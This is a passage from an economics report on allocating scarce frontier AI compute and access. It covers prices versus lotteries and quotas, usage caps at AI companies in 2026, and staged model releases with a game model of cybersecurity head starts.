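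- Equal rations: the variance of ε
- Market price: B²p² times the variance of λ

Price therefore does better than rationing when needs vary widely and incomes are similar, and worse in the opposite case. The variance due to need and the variance due to income add up to the total variance of demand at the market price, so price does better if more than half of that total remains among people with the same income. Suppose token use varies across laboratories with a variance of 100. If the variance among laboratories with equal budgets is still 70, need explains most of the difference and a price works better, but if it is only 30, equal quotas work better.

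Weitzman chose the simplest model that would give a clear formula, with straight-line demand and need unrelated to income. He left out what happens to the money buyers pay, but warned that this might matter more than anything in the formula.

### What a high bid reveals

Condorelli replaced need with whatever the planner cares about, such as lives saved. The planner can see some characteristics of each applicant and can learn willingness to pay from bids, but nothing else. The best method depends on how the expected social value of serving an applicant changes as their bid rises.

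If the value of serving a user rises with the user's bid, the planner should sell. If it falls, the planner would like to serve the lowest bidders first, but then everyone would bid low. The best available choice is to ignore bids and use a lottery, or a priority list based on what the planner can observe about users. In Condorelli's example of flu vaccine, people who meet many others at work spread the disease most, but they probably earn less and would pay less for a dose.

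If social value first rises and then falls with the bid, the planner should cap the bids and hold a lottery among those who reach the cap. If it first falls and then rises, the planner should set a minimum bid, sell to those who meet it and give away the rest by lottery.

From lowest bidder to highest, the five applicants have social values of $1,000, $20,000, $15,000, $6,000 and $10,000. A good rule is to charge $1,000 and draw lots among those who can pay. The fee removes the hobbyist, and each of the other four has a 50% chance, which produces $25,500 on average. That is the highest average possible with these applicants under any rule that never gives a higher bidder a worse chance than a lower one. The rule also produces more value than the reviewers do, at no cost.

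Condorelli concluded that having a nobler aim than revenue doesn't by itself give a planner a reason to abandon price, which weakens the case for many selection schemes. If hospitals that would save more lives bid more, selling to the highest bidder would save the most lives. Opponents of selling have to show that higher bidders would do less good, or at least that bids are unrelated to how much good a bidder would do.

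The planner also has to ban resale. If the five applicants could buy and sell places after the lottery, the maintainer would sell to the bank or the agency if it had won a place. The bank would always end up with one place. The laboratory would keep the other if it had won a place, since the agency would not pay the $9,000 that the place is worth to the laboratory. Otherwise the agency would get the second place. The average result would fall from $20,800 to $19,600.

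Resale helps if the only problem is a shortage of cash. In *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, Che, Gale and Kim (2012) found that random assignment followed by resale can beat a competitive market when buyers have limited budgets. The same is true in the example if only private values count. The auction produces $18,000 of value, because the laboratory can't afford a place worth $9,000 to it, while the lottery with resale averages $18,400. A maker who wants to help poorly funded users might therefore let them trade their allowances, but one who wants to support work that benefits others should not.

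### Poor users, and the good the revenue could do

In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers ask when a planner who cares about inequality should give things away. They assign each person a welfare weight, the value society places on that person having an extra dollar. The planner can't observe these weights but can guess them from labels such as income bracket and from willingness to pay. If one person offers $500,000 for a house and another offers $50,000, the second is probably poorer, but offers of $10 and $1 for a cinema ticket mostly reflect how much each person wants to see the film.

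They found two reasons to depart from a market price. One applies when a group's label shows that its members are badly off on average. If a dollar does more good in their hands than in the planner's budget, and every member places at least some value on the item being allocated, the planner should give the lowest-quality units free to those willing to pay least, by lottery if necessary. This also lets the planner lower the price of the better units.

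Giving everything away free is best only under much stronger conditions. If some members of the group hardly want the good, and those who would pay more are no needier than the rest, free allocation is best only if a dollar does at least twice as much good in the group as in the planner's budget. It is never best when the planner can send the group cash.

The other reason applies when a low bid is itself a sign of hardship. Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, considers a case where willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average welfare weight is 1, and everyone shares the revenue equally. As the bid r rises, the social value of serving that bidder changes at the rate 2 − λ(r), where λ(r) is the expected welfare weight of people who bid r, so social value falls only where λ(r) exceeds 2. A price is best unless this happens at some bids, in which case a cheaper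 option with a lottery may help, depending on the cost of supply.

Revenue matters in the five-applicant example too. The auction raises $6,000. If the maker could do $1.80 of good with each dollar, for example by later funding access for laboratories with little money, the auction would match the lottery's $20,800.

Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers say that when a government allocates public resources to corporations, the revenue from selling them probably does far more good than leaving that money with the applicants, so they expect selling to be best. This weakens one popular argument for restricted access to AI. Most applicants to programmes for the strongest models are organisations, and a security company that can't afford a model isn't poor in the way a homeless family is. To justify choosing organisations by something other than price, a maker needs to point to their effects on others,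 or to good projects that lenders refuse to finance.

### Large effects on others

Vaccines are a closer comparison, since much of their benefit goes to people other than the recipient. *An Economic Framework for Vaccine Prioritization* (Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues, 2023; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2024) combines private benefits, effects on others and welfare weights into one score for each person. A planner who could observe all of these would vaccinate people in order of their scores. In practice, the planner sees only labels such as age and profession, and has to decide whether prices would reveal anything more.

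A group should get free doses immediately if its label indicates a large enough benefit to others or a high enough welfare weight, and if revenue has little use elsewhere. Front-line health workers probably qualify. Within other groups, a price may help or hurt. Office workers whose employers will soon call them back would pay more for a dose and would also spread more infection, so a price directs doses to the right people. Drivers who live on their fares keep driving whatever the risk, while those with other income can stop. A price would favour drivers with other income, although vaccinating those who live on their fares would prevent more infections.

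The benefit of a vaccine dose also depends on what the person would do without it. Doctors have to see patients anyway, so vaccinating them prevents infections. For a professor who has been teaching from home, the benefit is being able to return to the classroom. Similarly, an applicant for early access to a frontier model gains little if it would do nearly as well with last year's model, however important its work.

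Akbarpour, Budish and colleagues conclude that a planner allocating vaccine doses should usually combine prices with priorities. If doses are free, the planner should serve one group after another, but with prices the groups overlap, so a teacher who will pay a lot may go before a health worker who will pay little. They add that prices encourage production, spare officials from verifying personal data and let people keep their circumstances private.

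All this requires some knowledge of how benefits to others vary with willingness to pay. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator who knows only the average benefit and wants the best result in the worst case. The worst case for a subsidy is that all the benefit comes from people who decline the good even with the subsidy. The regulator's best policy is then to set a minimum quantity for everyone or to leave the market alone. For a harmful activity, the minimum becomes a maximum. If the regulator knows that people who want the good more also tend to benefit others more, the best policy is a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit. Planning for the worst case is cautious, and a maker with even rough evidence about its users could probably do better by using that evidence.

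Harmful users change the comparison. If the example had a sixth applicant, a criminal gang that would pay $20,000 for access and do $500,000 of damage, the gang and the bank would win the auction and society would lose $470,000. Under a lottery, the gang would have a one-in-three chance of access, and the average loss would be about $143,000. Checking all six applicants for $600 each would cost $3,600. If the check always caught the gang, a lottery among the other five would produce an average net benefit of $17,200 after the cost of checking. If the check missed the gang more than about one time in ten, the maker would do better to leave both places empty.

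### Why queues waste effort, and when a lottery is better

Money paid in an auction goes to someone who can use it, but time spent in a queue is lost. Competition increases the loss because each winner has to wait as long as the last person who gives up. If all five original applicants valued an hour at $100, the bank and the laboratory would win, which is a better pair than the auction's winners. But each would wait 80 hours, losing $8,000 of time, which would reduce the value of the result from $25,000 to $9,000.

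A queue can still do better than a lottery if a few people value the good far more than everyone else does. Suppose five applicants compete for two places, with no effects on anyone else, and two of them value a place at $100,000 and three at $10,000. Each winner gives up $10,000 worth of time waiting, so together they gain $180,000, while a lottery would produce $92,000 on average. But when values are close together, waiting uses up most of the gain. If the five values run evenly from $6,000 to $10,000, the queue leaves the two winners with a total of only $3,000, compared with an average of $16,000 for a lottery.

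Long application forms, site visits and repeated renewals work partly as queues, since they take time and discourage people who want access less. They can be worthwhile if they also produce information. Kang reports that the worst-case argument favours random allocation when screening is wasteful. A planner who doesn't know whether persistent applicants do more good than others can't rely on persistence to identify better users, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance. This argument supports a lottery over a pure test of endurance, but it has little bearing on checks that detect criminals.

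Tokarski (2025), in *Screening with Tolls and Damages*, notes that people may suspect a lottery is rigged and that losers may enter again through relatives or other proxies. In Beijing, where the last digit of a number plate determined which days a car could be driven, households borrowed cars, swapped them or bought extra ones. A lottery for AI access would similarly reward anyone who could create many accounts, so it would need to verify identity.

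### Sorting users with a weaker version

A provider that also offers a weaker model can separate users by how much more they value the best one, without asking them anything. Suppose one customer would get $1,000 of value from the best model's summaries and $950 from a smaller model's. A researcher would get $10,000 of value from the best model and $4,000 from the smaller one. If the best model costs $100 more, the first customer chooses the smaller one and the researcher pays for the best.

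Offering a smaller model works well if it also uses less compute. Deliberately weakening a model that still uses just as much compute is harder to justify. Tokarski calls delays, usage limits and quality reductions *damages*, because they most burden the people who value the good most. Fees, forms and queues are *tolls*, which burden a person equally however much they value the good.

Suppose everyone already has access to an older model worth $800 to them. A new model is worth $1,000 to one applicant and $10,000 to another, and its maker has one place and wants to discourage the first applicant. A $200 toll would be enough. A delay would have to remove 20% of the new model's value to have the same effect, which would cost the second applicant $2,000. Tokarski proved that, with a single scarce good, any arrangement that uses damages such as delays can be replaced by one that uses only tolls,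 leaving some people better off and nobody worse off.

When two goods are scarce and people value them differently, damaging one can help. This is more likely when people who value one highly also value the other highly. Tolls can then leave many users almost indifferent between the two goods, with much of their gain already spent on the toll. Frontier models might fit this description, since a laboratory that gains a lot from the newest model probably also gains a lot from the previous one, but nobody seems to have measured whether this is so.

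A maker can also sort users by urgency without charging a price. Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021), in *Who Cares More?*, study a choice between a gamble on very good or very poor service and a guarantee of something in between. For example, a maker might offer either an even chance of access today or in six months, or certain access in one month. Suppose access today is worth 100 to everyone. If access is worth 20 to an urgent user in one month and 5 in six months, the gamble is worth 52.5 and the certain date 20, so the urgent user gambles. If the values for a patient user are 90 and 40, the gamble is worth 70 and the certain date 90, so the patient user takes the certain date. Ortoleva and colleagues proved that some menu of this kind always beats giving everyone the same lottery. The best menu sometimes denies service to some of the gamblers, even though there is enough for everyone,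 to deter patient users from gambling.

In *Incentive Compatible Two-Tiered Resource Allocation Without Money*, Cavallo applies this theory to computing jobs that could run on either a plentiful ordinary cluster or a scarce high-performance one. He uses lotteries and the threat of getting neither cluster to make users report truthfully how much the better one is worth to them.

This analysis assumes that the menu's designer wants the best result for society. A company may have other reasons to make its cheap option unattractive. *Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) gives an example in which a monopolist sells to 100 buyers, of whom 25 value the good at $1, 50 at $4 and 25 at $11. It charges $4. Then the government offers 25 free units by lottery. To keep the middle group, the seller would have to cut its price to $2, so it sells only to the top group, at $7.33. The other 75 people enter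 the lottery for 25 units, and the buyers' total gain falls from $175 to about $167. A free research allocation beside a paid model could have the same effect if the seller faced little competition, though Mekonnen finds that the effect fades as the number of sellers grows.

Kang and Watt (2024), in *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution*, show that a planner also has less influence over people who can buy elsewhere, because any scheme has to offer them at least as much as the outside market does. But the outside market can strengthen the case for a free basic version when poorer people tend to want lower quality.

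### The gasoline shortage of 1974

The strongest evidence against suppressing prices concerns how sellers distribute supply when every customer pays the same. In February 1974 the United States had about 9% less gasoline than usual, and price controls kept the pump price below the market level. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) uses surveys by the motorists' association AAA to show how unevenly the shortage fell. More than 90% of sampled stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems. An even shortage would have left every state slightly short.

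If prices had been free to rise, drivers in Connecticut would have offered more, and suppliers would have sent fuel there until the price difference disappeared. Under a single controlled price, a supplier earns the same everywhere, so a delivery cost that is one cent lower can redirect the whole flow, and prices elsewhere can't rise to draw any of it back. Albrecht and colleagues proved that this tends to leave some markets full and others empty, and that small changes in cost can reverse which markets are full and which are empty.

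Economists usually measure the harm of a price ceiling by the sales it prevents, assuming that the remaining supply goes to the buyers who value it most. Albrecht and colleagues estimate that the loss from sending gasoline to the wrong places was one to nine times the loss from prevented sales. The range is wide because nobody observed how much drivers in the states with the worst shortages would have paid. The estimate also excludes time spent in line. They cite earlier studies in which the value of that time alone could exceed what drivers saved from the lower price.

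Some of this could happen with AI. A company that charges every customer the same rate during a shortage has little immediate reason to care which of them gets the capacity. Minor conveniences, such as existing contracts or the nearest data centre, could then decide who is served. But the parallel is loose, because gasoline suppliers couldn't raise their prices, whereas an AI company sets its own and can direct its capacity centrally. It may also favour customers who will spend more later.

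The gasoline study also measures value by willingness to pay, so it would count a transfer from the bank to the hospital laboratory as a loss. It therefore can't be used to judge whether bids are the right measure. It does show that removing price isn't enough to make an allocation fair or even random, so a maker who abandons price has to replace it with a rule and enforce that rule.

### How well the assumptions fit AI access

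Supply is fixed in the economic models, which fits a shortage of compute. When access is limited because of the risk of misuse, the developer chooses how many users to admit. It then needs a threshold for who is safe enough, which neither an auction nor a lottery provides.

Most of these allocation models limit each person to one unit. AI access comes in tokens, so a maker can give everyone a small allowance and sell the rest. That makes Weitzman's comparison of quotas and prices more relevant than a contest for two places. Combining the two would cost makers almost nothing, since they already meter every account.

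The maker of a hosted model can only partly enforce the ban on resale. It can close an account that someone has sold, but users can still sell the model's answers. For example, a laboratory with special access could run an advertising agency's requests for a fee, and the compute would go to the agency's work, as it would in an auction.

In the models, applicants also can't change what the planner sees. In practice they may hire consultants to write proposals or pay for lobbying, and this spending is as wasteful as time spent in a queue.

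No study cited here tests the most important assumption, which is about whether organisations that would pay more for a frontier model also do more good with it. The answer may differ by field. Large banks and software companies can pay a lot for cybersecurity tools, and their customers benefit when they fix a flaw, which favours selling access. But volunteers who maintain widely used free software protect many more people and have little money, which favours selecting them. A model's maker could test the assumption by recording what vetted applicants would pay, giving some of them access by lottery, and comparing what the winners and losers had achieved a year later.

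## Sharing out too little computing power

A seller with too little of something can raise the price until demand falls to match supply. AI companies have mostly avoided this. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that when Anthropic runs short of compute, it can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere. AI and cloud companies tried all of these in 2026, and Anthropic even cut the price of its best model that November.

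### Rate limits and caps

A rate limit restricts how much an account can send in a short period, such as a minute, while a cap restricts the total over several hours or a week. Companies use both because a rate limit keeps bursts of requests from overloading the servers but may not stop a program from working steadily all night. A five-hour cap limits more of this steady use, but someone whose software runs day and night can still use up the allowance in each of the week's 33 five-hour periods.

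Anthropic therefore added weekly limits in August 2025. In an announcement that Willison (2025) quoted, it estimated that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers and mentioned people who ran Claude Code, its programming tool, around the clock. According to VentureBeat, most subscribers to the largest plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, but only 24 to 40 hours, or less than six hours a day, with the stronger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so even the lower Sonnet figure allowed one session to run nonstop and another to run almost half the time.

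Everyone below the cap is served in order of arrival, whatever the work is for. Caps therefore suit people with modest, regular needs, and they encourage users to save the strongest model for hard jobs. They also give an advantage to anyone who can get a second account. Anthropic complained in 2025 that some subscribers were sharing accounts or reselling access.

If unused allowance expires at each reset, subscribers also have a reason to use it on work they don't need. *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), The AI Downside's collection of complaints from online forums, quotes users who felt pushed to sit down at the keyboard whenever their allowance reset, though forum posts can't show how common this is.

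### Peak hours at Anthropic

Demand for AI models rises during working hours, so a company can run short of chips in the morning and have some to spare at night. From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic doubled subscribers' usage limits outside weekday peak hours and didn't count the extra use towards their weekly limits. Before the offer ended, the company also began to penalise use during peak hours. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that an Anthropic employee explained the change in a thread on X after days of complaints.

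Anthropic relaxed its usage limits in May, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* and *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 13–28 March | Double allowance outside weekday peak hours | Claude apps, including Claude Code |
| Late March | Five-hour allowance runs down faster from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays | Free, Pro and Max plans |
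| 6 May | Double five-hour allowance in Claude Code | Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans |
| 6 May | End of the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code | Pro and Max plans |
| 13 May–31 August | Weekly allowance in Claude Code 50% higher | Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans |

Peak-hour limits favor people who can reschedule their work. A programmer can leave a long job for the evening, but a teacher who needs help before a 9 a.m. class can't wait. The limits also affect some time zones more than others. The peak covered the morning in New York and the afternoon in London, but in Tokyo it ran from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., so office workers there would hardly have noticed the limits.

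The burden also depended on what people paid. Anthropic expected about 7% of users to reach limits they wouldn't have reached before. Pro subscribers, on the $20 plan, were affected most, while only about 2% of those on the largest plan would notice a difference.

The May changes are good evidence that the March limits reflected a real shortage. Anthropic announced them together with a contract for all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, which would give it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. If the limits had been meant only to push subscribers onto more expensive plans, the company would have had little reason to loosen them when the chips arrived. However, the higher weekly allowance was a temporary promotion, which Anthropic could end without announcing a cut.

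### Waiting lists and reserved capacity

A company can protect its existing customers by making new ones wait or turning them away. *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (The Business Index, 2026) reported that Microsoft had refused paying customers because it lacked computing capacity, and had lost ground to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as a result. A waiting list wastes less effort than a physical queue because applicants can do other things while they wait. But it favours people who heard about the service early, and it encourages customers to keep accounts they hardly use in case they can't get back in.

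Large customers can avoid the wait by reserving capacity months or years ahead. According to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in the autumn that AWS had sold most of its large blocks through 2027 and had already allocated part of 2028. AWS holds back some capacity for customers who rent by the hour or use AI models through its Bedrock service. But engineers discussing Jassy's remarks described trouble getting ordinary servers on demand, at AWS and elsewhere.

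Customers pay to reserve computing power, but the highest bidder on the day doesn't necessarily get it. A hospital with an urgent project in December may find that a retailer booked the machines in January. The system favours organisations that can predict their needs and commit large sums. It also gives them a reason to book too much, since running out would do them more harm than having some left over. In early December, brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggested that some AI start-ups had done this and were quietly looking for customers to rent the excess.

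Great wealth doesn't guarantee access either. Google reportedly limited how much Meta could use its Gemini models, which delayed some of Meta's projects (Curry, 2026, *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges*). Meta could presumably have paid more, but it also competes with Google in AI, so Google may not have been eager to put it ahead of other customers.

### Features and default settings

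Companies can also save compute by changing what a plan includes. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans to run OpenClaw, a third-party tool that carries out long tasks by calling an AI model repeatedly. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude, but had to pay by the token. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said in Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits* that "we are prioritizing our customers using our products and API" (the API is the metered service for programmers).

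Customers who use the company's own apps therefore come first. That saves compute if outside tools use more of it, but it also helps the company keep its subscribers away from rival products. Anthropic's notice doesn't give outsiders enough information to tell the two motives apart.

Default settings ration computing power less visibly. As Heim explained to Scientific American, ChatGPT's Auto mode decides whether a question needs a model that thinks for a long time or one that answers immediately, and Anthropic began defaulting users to Sonnet rather than its strongest model. Some weeks before the March limits, Cherny said that Claude Code's default for how much the model thinks was lower than before. Many users lose nothing, because a question about the weather doesn't need the best model. Users with hard questions lose out if they don't know they can change the setting.

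OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while use of its programming tool Codex was growing to four million developers a week. By dropping a whole product, a company chooses between kinds of work, which it can't do by capping each account.

### The share kept for research

Anthropic's own researchers compete with its customers for chips. Of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third (under $3 billion) to serving customers, according to an estimate reported by Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

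Small changes in this division would matter a great deal to customers. Suppose research gets 60% of the compute and customers get 30%. Moving one sixth of the research share to customers would increase their supply by a third without any new chips. The shortage customers experience therefore results partly from the company's decision about how much compute to give research.

Sam Manning of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, told Fast Company Middle East that dividing compute between research and customers is "a super consequential decision" for developers. A company that devotes too little compute to research may fall behind its rivals, and one that devotes too little to service annoys its paying customers. Research may also benefit customers later, if it leads to a model that gives the same answers with less compute. But customers have no say in the choice, and internal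 teams don't have to outbid them for compute. Within the company, allocation favours teams that can persuade managers that their experiments will matter to the next model.

### Paying to go first

Anthropic also charges by speed. The coding session that costs $1.00 on Fable 5.2 at the normal rate costs $2.00 in fast mode and $0.50 in a batch, which takes longer. Customers choose based on how soon they need the answer, so someone with a deadline can pay four times as much as someone who can wait.

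The batch discount and the March promotion both encouraged people to use spare capacity, but they differ in what happens to a user who can't wait. Under a peak-hour cap, a Pro subscriber repairing a shop's broken payment page had the same allowance as one writing a birthday poem. With paid priority, the subscriber repairing the page could spend another dollar and go ahead. The price helps here because that subscriber knows what a working payment page is worth. It helps much less when someone with no money has an urgent medical question, or when nobody knows the value of a research question.

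Larger subscriptions fall somewhere in between. A Max subscriber pays monthly for priority on every job, however unimportant, so price determines which people go first but not which tasks.

### Why companies don't simply raise the price

Competition is probably the main reason companies keep prices low. Manning said that early prices were low partly to build market share, and that customers had received far more value than they paid for. A customer who leaves during a shortage may not come back when it ends. In April, Alibaba went as far as offering its Qwen-3.6 model free through the service OpenRouter, and people used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in a day. But higher prices don't always drive users away. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised its token prices by 83% since the start of the year, and customers seemed willing to pay for programming and other valuable work.

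Subscriptions make it hard to ease a shortage that lasts a few hours each day by raising prices. A monthly fee is the same at 9 a.m. as at midnight, and raising it would also charge more to people who never use the service at peak hours. Long contracts have a similar effect, because a company that has promised a price for two years can't change it when demand jumps. The company then has to reduce use among customers without such contracts.

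Those customers also bring in less money. The investor research site Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. That averages about $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. An hour of poor service for the large customers therefore puts far more revenue at risk than an hour of poor service for the small ones.

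A sudden price rise would also look like profiteering, which could harm a company's reputation. Nobody knows how long a shortage will last, and a company can raise or lower a cap within days. This suits a company that can't forecast demand and would lose huge sums if it built too many data centres.

Cutting a plan's usage allowance effectively raises its price. If a $20 plan includes a quarter less use, each unit costs a third more. OpenAI removed a five-hour cap for ChatGPT Plus users in the summer of 2026. In late August it restored the cap for Codex and another tool, Work, which set off a week of complaints, according to The AI Downside. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported that in December, subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan accused the company of reducing their quota without telling them. Many of the complaints to OpenAI and Anthropic were about unpredictable limits,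 which make it hard to plan work because customers don't know what they'll get, as they would with a posted price.

### Why heavy users strain flat plans

Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month for a programming assistant, and each hour of use costs the company 50 cents. Ninety-five of them use it for 20 hours a month, and the other five leave it running all month, for 720 hours each.

| | 95 light users | 5 heavy users | All 100 |
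|---|---|---|---|
| Hours used | 1,900 | 3,600 | 5,500 |
| Fees | $1,900 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Cost of service | $950 | $1,800 | $2,750 |
| Gain or loss | $950 | −$1,700 | −$750 |

Five people use 65% of the compute and turn a profitable plan into a loss. The company could raise the fee to $27.50 and break even, but light users would then pay $27.50 for a service that costs $10 to provide. Some would leave for a rival or pay by the token. If all the light users left, the fee would have to rise to $360 to break even.

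A cap of 100 hours a month works better for the company. It does not affect 95% of subscribers, and it frees 3,100 hours and gains the company $800. This helps explain why Anthropic aimed its weekly limits at such a small group. One subscriber on a $200 plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of the model, which is at least 100 times the fee, although serving that user presumably cost the company less than the list price.

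The cap limits heavy users whether or not they are wasting compute. One of the five might maintain software that thousands of people use, and another might have forgotten to switch a program off. Charging by the token would make both think about the cost, and OpenAI moved some way towards this in April, when it began counting tokens rather than messages in Codex. People may be especially careless when someone else pays. Meta ran an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by token use, and they used more than 60 trillion tokens in a month before the company took it down.

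### Whether the shortage will last

By late 2026 there was evidence both for and against a continuing shortage. Those who expect it to continue can cite the companies that sell compute. In July, Jassy said that Amazon wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, even after raising its planned spending for the year to $220 billion (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). Google's cloud business had $514 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil (Hsiao 2026, *Alphabet 2Q26*). These sellers have an interest in making demand look strong, but the sums they are spending suggest that they believe it is.

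Anthropic's accounts show some strain too. The ratio of its revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which it wouldn't have done if it had spare chips.

In November, chips began to look easier to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". The research firm SemiAnalysis found that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about 23% below the market rate. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter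 *AI*, argued that new curbs on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad could free more capacity for American developers.

Other figures make a general glut doubtful. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the week to 28 November, rents rose for one Blackwell model, the B200, and for two older models, including the H200, but fell for the more expensive Blackwell B300. The rental market also covers only chips that are not under long contracts, so a few start-ups giving up servers can lower rents there while Amazon's large blocks remain full. And Anthropic may have returned the H200s because it had better chips on the way.

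The fall in token prices is just as hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price paid per token dropped by 39% in a month, while total spending rose by only 8%. Some of that drop may have come from customers moving to cheaper models, which would be weak evidence about the supply of the best ones. But the 79% rise in use shows how quickly demand can absorb new capacity.

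Heim expected higher prices to end the shortage eventually, while Manning expected compute to stay scarce for the foreseeable future. New data centres will ease the shortage slowly. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom for five gigawatts only starts to deliver in 2027, and Microsoft plans to reach more than 38 gigawatts, three times its present capacity, by 2032. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also intends to set up its own data centres. Chip factories limit the pace, because a manufacturer can go bankrupt if it builds for demand that never arrives.

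Ordinary use will most likely become cheap and plentiful while each new frontier model starts out scarce, because more people will want the strongest model when it arrives and it may need more compute for each answer. Limits should then tighten at launch and loosen as chips arrive, as they did at Anthropic between March and May. If chips become plentiful and the limits on the best models don't change, a shortage of compute will no longer be a good explanation for them.

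## Staged deployment and the length of a head start

Staged deployment means releasing a model to successive groups of users. A company short of chips may do this to spread the load, but OpenAI did it in 2019 with a model small enough to give to everyone at once. Early users get a head start, a period when they have the model and others don't. Its length matters most in cybersecurity, where the same model can help one person repair a program and another break into it.

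### From GPT-2 to the gradient of release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019, but at first published only a version about a twelfth of that size. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse cheaply. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime it watched for misuse and let a few outside research groups study the larger versions.

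The delay gave OpenAI less control than it had planned. In August, two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the caution worked or because the model was never very dangerous.

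OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on its servers. In June 2020 it opened a private beta for users it had approved from a waiting list. The service brought in revenue and let OpenAI cut off customers who misused the model. The waiting list lasted until November 2021. In July 2022, about two years after the beta began, an international group of researchers published BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size.

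Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer lets people use a model through a service that limits what they can do with it and stops them from copying or altering it. Shevlane wanted to keep safe uses widely available while preventing dangerous ones, so that a developer wouldn't have to choose between publishing a model and hiding it.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, described a wider range of choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The options run from a fully closed model, through staged release and several forms of hosted access, to downloadable weights and a fully open system. Openness lets more outsiders study and improve a model, but it leaves the maker less able to prevent misuse. Closed release gives the maker more control over how the model is used, but it also concentrates power in the maker.

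Neither framework gives a formula for how long a stage should last. GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each, and OpenAI had little evidence on whether that was too short or too long.

### A game about when to release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating the length of a head start for models that can find flaws in software. It starts from the way the software industry handles a newly found flaw. The finder usually tells the software's maker privately and waits, normally for 90 days, before telling anyone else. This gives the maker time to patch the flaw before attackers learn of it.

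AI weakens this arrangement because attackers can use it to find the same flaw themselves. Landolt and colleagues therefore propose giving defenders an advantage in ability rather than information. Defenders would have the new model for a time while attackers had only the previous one.

Their theory is a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing W, the number of rounds for which only the defender has the new model. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, because a leader commits first and the others respond. If W is zero, the lab releases the model to everyone at once. The lab can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model.

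The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it to users. The attacker only has to detect the flaw and prepare an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. Each side attempts one step per round, and the attempt succeeds with probability κ, which depends on the step and the model. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds. Since a step takes 1/κ rounds on average, a series of steps takes

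average time = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃ + …

Once ready, the attacker can do damage in every later round. A patch reduces the damage only as users install it. If a fully exposed flaw costs d per round, then r rounds after the patch ships the cost is

damage = d × (1 − min(1, ρr))

where ρ is the share of users who install the patch each round. The attacker also gains an alternative route when the patch ships, because a repair gives away something about the flaw.

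The attacker tries to make the total damage as large as possible, and the defender tries to make it as small as possible. Landolt and colleagues solve the contest backwards, finding each side's best choice in the last round, then in the round before, and so on to the start. This gives the defender's welfare u(W), which is minus the expected damage, less a small charge for each action the defender takes. The lab then picks the W that maximises

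U(W) = u(W) − cW

where c is the cost to the lab of each round of delay. With an embargo, the lab pays this cost for all 48 rounds of the game.

### A race between equals

Suppose each uncertain step has a 50% chance of success per round, so it takes two rounds on average:

- Defender: 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 rounds
- Attacker: 2 + 2 = 4 rounds

Now suppose both sides get the same better model, which makes every step certain to succeed. The defender then needs four rounds and the attacker two, so the defender still finishes later. The attacker's time falls by half but the defender's by only 43%, because shipping the fix takes one round with either model.

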